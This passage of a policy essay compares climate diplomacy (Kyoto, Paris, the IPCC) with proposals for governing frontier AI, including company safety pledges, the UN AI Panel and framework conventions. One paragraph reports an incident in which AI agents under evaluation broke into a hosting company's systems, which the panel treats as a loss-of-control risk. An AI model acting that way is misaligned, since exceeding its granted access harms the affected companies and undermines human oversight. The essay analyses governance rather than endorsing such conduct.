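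The calculation for 10 units, which seems to settle the matter against Paris, assumes that all ten states take part. Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, drops this assumption. In his model, each state first decides whether to join, knowing that nobody will punish it for staying out. States then cut emissions and invest in renewable energy over many years. Benefits and costs have the same form as in the example, and states differ only in their energy demand and starting technology.

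The members then choose their cuts, and the result depends on *w*, the weight that a state's cut gives to the interests of every other member. In Kyoto's negotiations one government's concession depended on another's, so Harstad treats *w* as high (its maximum is 1). Under pledge and review each government chooses for itself, so *w* is low. For a fixed membership, a lower *w* means smaller cuts, less investment and a worse result for everyone. But a demanding treaty gives states more reason to stay out, and Harstad shows that the number of members is 1 + 2/*w*, rounded down.

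Under his formulas, 2/9 is the highest value for pledges at which all ten states would join.

| Arrangement | Members | Restraint by each member | Total restraint by all ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | – | 10 |
| Negotiated targets (*w* = 1) | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Pledges (*w* = 2/9) | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Negotiated targets, if nobody could stay out | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Only three states accept negotiated targets, because a fourth would get 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out. Pledges produce almost twice as much restraint as negotiated targets, but still less than a third of the ideal amount.

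Pledges lose this advantage when enough states would join on any terms. If seven of the ten would, those seven do better with negotiated targets. Harstad makes the same calculation for the real treaties, setting *w* at 1/97, which gives Paris 195 members. He finds that the committed countries prefer a Kyoto-style treaty when there are more than 28 of them. By his count, 37 countries accepted targets in the 1990s and several then refused a second round, which would explain the move to Paris.

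This explanation is neat, but it doesn't test the model, because Harstad chose *w* to match the Paris Agreement's membership. Without the assumption that some countries would join anyway, the model also predicts only three members for Kyoto.

Harstad's argument is probably the best defence of Paris, but it does not apply well to frontier AI. In his model, pledges achieve more than negotiated limits because many countries matter to the climate and few will commit to deep cuts. But two countries own about four fifths of the world's AI computing power. If only two or three states matter, all of them join even when *w* is 1, and negotiated limits achieve more than pledges. The model leaves out military rivalry, so it cannot show that Washington and Beijing would join, but it gives no reason to expect that pledges between them would achieve more than negotiated limits.

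### Whether review makes pledges stronger

Pledges might still work if public criticism led states to promise more and keep their word. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this on 195 students in Germany, in groups of five. Each player received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each of the five players €0.05. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each player lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100.

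A group had only 25 black chips, so it had to give up expensive red ones to reduce the danger. Above 50 chips, each red chip cost the player who gave it up €1 and was worth €2.25 to the group but only €0.45 to that player. The players first chose a group target, then announced individual pledges, and then contributed in two rounds. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another, either before contributing, between the rounds or at the end.

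In every version, average pledges fell short of the targets and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading mostly raised the targets and pledges. Contributions rose noticeably only when the grades came at the end, too late for anyone to respond to them. They were then 19% higher than without grades, and the average chance of the €20 loss fell from 84% to 62%. This difference was not quite statistically significant, but with only ten groups in each of the two versions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

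A few free riders greatly reduced their groups' contributions. Of the 39 groups, 11 contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of those 11 had a player who gave five or fewer in the first round. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer chips averaged 1.66 such players. Other players saw the low contributions and cut their own in the second round.

The students played for real only once, while governments face a new review every few years, so reputation may matter more under the Paris Agreement than it did in the experiment. But the students knew exactly how much everyone had given, and a government reviewing another country's AI pledge would have much worse information.

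### What Paris has achieved

Many countries have been late even in submitting their pledges, which is the binding part of Paris. Only about two thirds had submitted new pledges by October 2026, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If governments kept these pledges in full, global emissions in 2035 would be 11–15% lower than in 2025. UNEP's scenario for staying below 2°C requires a 24% cut, and its most ambitious remaining scenario, in which warming passes 1.5°C and later returns to it, requires 45%.

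According to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), the same UNEP report projects warming of 2.6°C this century if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. The projection for pledges has risen from 2.3–2.5°C in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), which warned that the coming American withdrawal would add about 0.1°C.

The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026. The United States had previously left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021, and *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026) notes that it is the only country to have quit twice. *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (WRI, 2026) records that earlier in January President Trump had also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention and from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement,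 so a future president would have to rejoin both.

The United States left the Paris Agreement even though it had chosen its own target, faced no penalty for missing it, and was joined by China and India. This seriously weakens the argument that Kyoto's binding targets caused the American refusal. Still, Paris's flexible terms did bring the United States in for a time, which Kyoto's terms never did. Other governments also stayed in Paris after the Americans left, whereas Canada, Japan and Russia all abandoned Kyoto's targets after the United States refused them.

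Defenders of the Paris Agreement reply that the climate outlook has improved a great deal. When governments adopted it, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to a UNEP estimate reported by Dawn, so current policies have cut the projection by more than a degree. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP gives the agreement a key role in the improvement.

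Some of the improvement had other causes. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and the German subsidies and Chinese factories that made solar panels cheap began well before 2015. Paris may have sped up their spread by persuading investors that climate policy would last, but nobody has measured by how much. Economists could compare Kyoto's members with countries that had no targets, but almost every country joined Paris, so there is no comparison group. It seems reasonable to credit the agreement with part of the improvement, but there is no good way to say how much.

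### The pledges that AI companies and governments have made

AI already has a small version of pledge and review, though most of the pledges come from companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. Each framework was to define the level of risk that the company considered intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below these limits. As in the Paris Agreement, each participant chose its own limits.

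By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to the research organisation METR. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these 12 against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored only 52%.

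The Seoul commitments have no official reviewer, so outsiders have had to check whether companies keep them. In August 2025, *Time* magazine reported that 60 British politicians had accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. The dispute could not be settled because the commitments are loosely worded and nobody has the authority to interpret them.

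The frameworks have still mattered, because legislators later built on them. California now requires large developers to publish such frameworks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for them. This is the strongest evidence for AI pledges, although the promises became binding only through legislation.

Governments have promised less than the companies have. The United States and Britain declined to sign the 2025 Paris summit declaration, even though it was only a statement of intent, as InnovationAus' *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?* points out. After the 2026 New Delhi summit, Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* described the United States as accepting only voluntary coordination.

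The latest attempt is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that month that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed it. They agreed to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. The Paris Agreement, by contrast, obliges its members to submit new pledges on a schedule and report on the old ones. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, even though its terms are easier than those of the Paris Agreement.

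## The case for starting with a scientific panel and a framework treaty

Governments that reject binding limits on AI and have no good way to compare one another's pledges might still agree on the evidence and on a general treaty. Climate diplomacy began that way. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the climate convention in 1992 and the binding Kyoto targets in 1997. Some proposals would follow the same order for AI, starting with a scientific panel, then a framework convention that sets aims and institutions, and then protocols that set specific obligations.

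In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the lawyers Villalobos and Maas argue that leaving the details to later protocols would give states time to learn what AI systems can do and which rules work. A treaty that fixed everything at the start might lock in bad rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

### Did the science cause the climate treaties?

The order of events does not show that one step caused the next. The Toronto conference called for emissions cuts in June 1988, months before the IPCC first met. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the IPCC that December, it asked the new panel to consider what a climate convention might contain, so governments were already considering a treaty before the panel reported. The 1990 assessment was also fairly cautious. The panel was certain that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, but it did not expect observations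 to show this unequivocally for a decade or more. Governments still opened treaty negotiations within six months.

The second assessment, finished in December 1995, reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Governments had agreed eight months earlier, in the Berlin Mandate, to negotiate stronger commitments, but the finding still seems to have mattered. When the United States came out in favour of binding targets in July 1996, its chief negotiator, Tim Wirth, cited the assessment as a reason. The Senate, however, objected to China's exemption, and climate science could not have answered that objection.

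Governments can agree to binding limits before scientists agree on the science. They adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

The IPCC's clearest contribution to Kyoto was technical. The protocol required countries to estimate their emissions with methods that the IPCC had accepted, and to convert emissions of six gases into one unit using the IPCC's figures for how strongly each gas warms the planet. Without that unit, negotiators could not have written the targets as single percentages or let countries trade allowances. AI has no such unit. A scientific panel that produced accepted tests for dangerous capabilities would be useful to any later agreement, even if its reports did not change any government's mind about whether to have one.

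### How the IPCC works

According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026), the IPCC is an intergovernmental body with 195 member countries, whose delegates meet in plenary and elect a Bureau of climate experts to lead each assessment cycle. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of warming, and ways to cut emissions. The IPCC does no research of its own. Hundreds of unpaid scientists assess thousands of published papers and draft a long report for each working group.

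Outside experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone review the last. Delegates then approve a short "summary for policymakers" line by line, by consensus, while the authors check that every change fits the full report. Governments cannot rewrite the science this way, but they can leave findings out of the summary. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary, although the charts stayed in the full report.

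Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute a finding later, because its own delegates accepted the wording. It also slows the IPCC, whose assessment cycles take six to seven years, and gives every government a chance to obstruct it.

The current cycle began in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed when to publish its three main reports. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) describes two camps. Most countries, including many small island states and rich countries, want all three reports in 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake. A smaller but growing group, including China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, wants more time, arguing that a compressed schedule would overburden reviewers and authors from developing countries. Some observers doubt this is the real motive, since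 several small island states with even less capacity favour the faster schedule.

The IPCC's talks in Addis Ababa in October 2026 were the sixth in a row to end without a timetable for its reports. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options that remained. All four put the physical science report in April or May 2028 and the last of the three reports between September 2028 and July 2029. Governments have spent almost three years on this dispute, and the remaining options differ by at most ten months on the date of the last report.

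The failure also left the IPCC without a budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that delegates agreed on one at an online session in early December but postponed the timetable decision again, to a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's upbeat announcement "misleading" because work would continue only under very difficult conditions. The panel is also short of money, and the United States, which President Trump ordered out of the IPCC in January 2026, had provided 30% of direct contributions over its history.

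### The UN AI Panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) by resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Its design omits most of the steps at which governments can delay the IPCC's work.

| | IPCC | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 governments | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Who chooses the experts | The Bureau chooses authors, mostly from government nominees | The General Assembly appoints members from the Secretary-General's shortlist |
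| Main reports | One assessment every six to seven years | One report a year |
| Other reports | Special reports and guidance on measuring emissions | Short thematic briefs |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summaries | The Panel itself |

The Panel's remit covers AI's opportunities, risks and impacts but excludes military uses. The Panel therefore cannot assess some of the evidence that the United States and China would care about most, because military rivalry is one of the main obstacles to an agreement between them.

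The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, the Associated Press reported. An American diplomat called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The US government had helped to create the IPCC, but it rejected this Panel before the Panel had published anything.

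The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its first findings on 1 July, whereas the IPCC had needed almost two years. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules but may find that it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. The report was ready for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to GDN Online, the organisers did not intend the meeting to produce a treaty.

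The first thematic brief followed on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. It assessed a breach that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives the main conclusion that stopping this incident does not guarantee that humans can reliably control AI agents today, particularly as the agents become more capable. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. A comparable assessment would have taken years under the IPCC's procedure.

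The Panel's work is easy to confuse with the International AI Safety Report because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The report is older. It grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and about 30 countries nominated experts to advise on it. It deals with the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN Panel has a broader mandate from the whole UN membership, with seven subject areas that also include the economy, human rights and culture.

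### The dispute over the Panel's design

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that a scientific panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that the two are in tension (*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026). Governments trust a panel that responds to their priorities, but too much government involvement makes its findings less credible, and too little can make them irrelevant to policy.

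This disagreement ran through the negotiations over the Panel. Developing countries wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and to play a larger part in nominating experts. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not settle the details, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the Panel would set its own rules. At the IPCC, the plenary of governments sets such rules.

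Oweke also notes that the thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. IPCC reviews are frustratingly slow, but they catch mistakes. A panel that comments on an incident within months will sometimes have to correct itself, and a government that dislikes its findings could use the corrections to dismiss the rest.

Other critics question the Panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the Panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. It also published no declarations of its members' interests. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. They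 want the Panel to publish its members' interests, set up a conflict-of-interest committee and draw its money from a common pool. They also want a firewall between the scientists and their secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy agenda.

They also asked in July whether governments would filter the Panel's text. The September press release states that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval, but it does not explain how the Panel chooses its topics or what happens when members disagree. The preliminary report notes only that no member endorses every point, and Tucker and colleagues would rather it set out the competing views.

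Their most serious criticism is that the Panel relied heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission, but scientists who want to study an unreleased AI model need access from its developer, which neither the General Assembly nor the Panel can compel. An AI panel modeled on the IPCC would therefore lack the access to evidence that helped make the IPCC useful, unless governments also required developers to share data. Disclosing members' interests is sensible but would not provide that access.

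The IPCC comparison does not clearly favour either design. Government approval gave the IPCC's findings diplomatic weight, but it did not bring the United States into Kyoto, and it now allows a minority of governments to delay the reports. The UN AI Panel does not need government approval for its findings, which seems better for a subject that changes every few months. But no government has accepted those findings, and the United States can ignore them more easily than a summary its own delegates had approved.

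### What an AI framework convention would contain

According to Villalobos and Maas, most framework conventions state the treaty's objectives, impose broad duties, and create bodies, such as a regular conference of the parties, to negotiate the protocols. The duties are binding from the start but are often so vague that states can meet them without doing much.

Villalobos and Maas think such a convention could prevent a split. Without one, they foresee the United States and its allies agreeing on model safety while China leads developing countries into a separate treaty on sharing AI's benefits. A single convention could cover both subjects in general terms and leave the details to protocols.

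The fullest outline comes from Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Their convention would set three objectives: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. Possible protocols would cover access to AI, military uses and the concentration of power, among other subjects. They would start with a protocol on public safety, which would sort AI systems into four tiers:

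- Low-risk systems would need no international regulation.
- Higher-risk systems would need licences based on common safety standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run very high-risk systems.
- Nobody could develop systems that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed.

A political council would make the main decisions with advice from a scientific commission, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. The top two tiers are about as demanding as anything in the treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Calling the arrangement a framework convention makes the first agreement easier to sign, but the United States and China would still have to accept the protocol, and they would have the same reasons to refuse it as to refuse any other binding limit.

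### The charge of delay

The obvious objection to this approach is that it takes too long. Kyoto came five and a half years after the climate convention and took seven more to enter into force. If the UN AI Panel's report of July 2026 is the counterpart of the IPCC's first assessment, the same schedule would produce a framework convention in spring 2028 and a binding protocol in late 2033, which would take effect around the end of 2040. Most governments have paid attention to general-purpose AI only since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a shorter period than the gap between the climate convention and Kyoto.

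Framework conventions do not have to be this slow. Villalobos and Maas note that the Montreal Protocol followed its parent convention by less than three years, and that the two entered into force four months apart. But they note that the biodiversity convention's two main protocols entered into force ten and 21 years after the convention did. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states tend to choose a framework convention because they have already reached a stalemate, so the protocols are bound to be difficult.

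Both proposals respond by dropping much of the climate sequence. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would adopt the convention and its first protocol as soon as possible and improve them over time. A core group of states could start the protocol before the rest joined. Villalobos and Maas propose a "hybrid" convention, with firm rules where states already agree and vaguer duties elsewhere. It would ban certain kinds of AI, and an international body would verify compliance from the start. It would also list the protocols that states had to negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and could make access to members' markets depend on meeting its standards.

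The hybrid relies on more agreement than states have shown. Villalobos and Maas cite General Assembly resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as evidence of common ground, but that phrase doesn't commit any state to a ban. One ban they suggest would cover highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies now compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so agreement on that ban looks less likely than when Villalobos and Maas suggested it.

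Deadlines for protocols would help less than they seem to. Governments met the Berlin Mandate's deadline, finishing the Kyoto Protocol in two years and eight months. Most of the delay came afterwards, before enough states had ratified the treaty for it to take effect. An AI convention could shorten that delay by setting a low threshold for entry into force, or by letting states apply a protocol provisionally before then, as they did with the 1947 trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization. Either method would let willing states start sooner but wouldn't bring in unwilling ones.

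AI already has one framework convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026) estimates that the negotiations took about two years, much less than the climate sequence. But the convention focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Villalobos and Maas object that it makes exceptions for national security, defence and work on AI systems before their release. The negotiations were quick in part because they left out the activities that a treaty on frontier AI would most need to cover.

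### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to start work on a global framework for managing AI risks. He was speaking at the end of a special AI safety summit in Bridgetown, hosted by the UN and Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop the framework within a year and back it with independent oversight. According to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026), his proposals included shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and help for countries that lack the means to carry them out.

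The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urged governments and companies to invest in AI capacity in developing countries. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted more control for small states, including the power to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. President Macron of France argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market. This requirement would add the kind of economic pressure that Villalobos and Maas recommend, though the Paris Call requires little.

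Guterres told the Security Council the next day that the UN AI Panel gives all countries the same evidence and the Global Dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted governments to use both to agree on common baselines for frontier AI. In the same speech he called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but he did not ask for the AI risk framework to be binding.

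A year is a short but plausible time to negotiate a general text. Governments negotiated the climate convention in about 15 months, with the United States taking part. This time the US government has voted against the scientific panel and opposes strong regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate. The Panel's next annual report is due by the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, about six months before Guterres's deadline.
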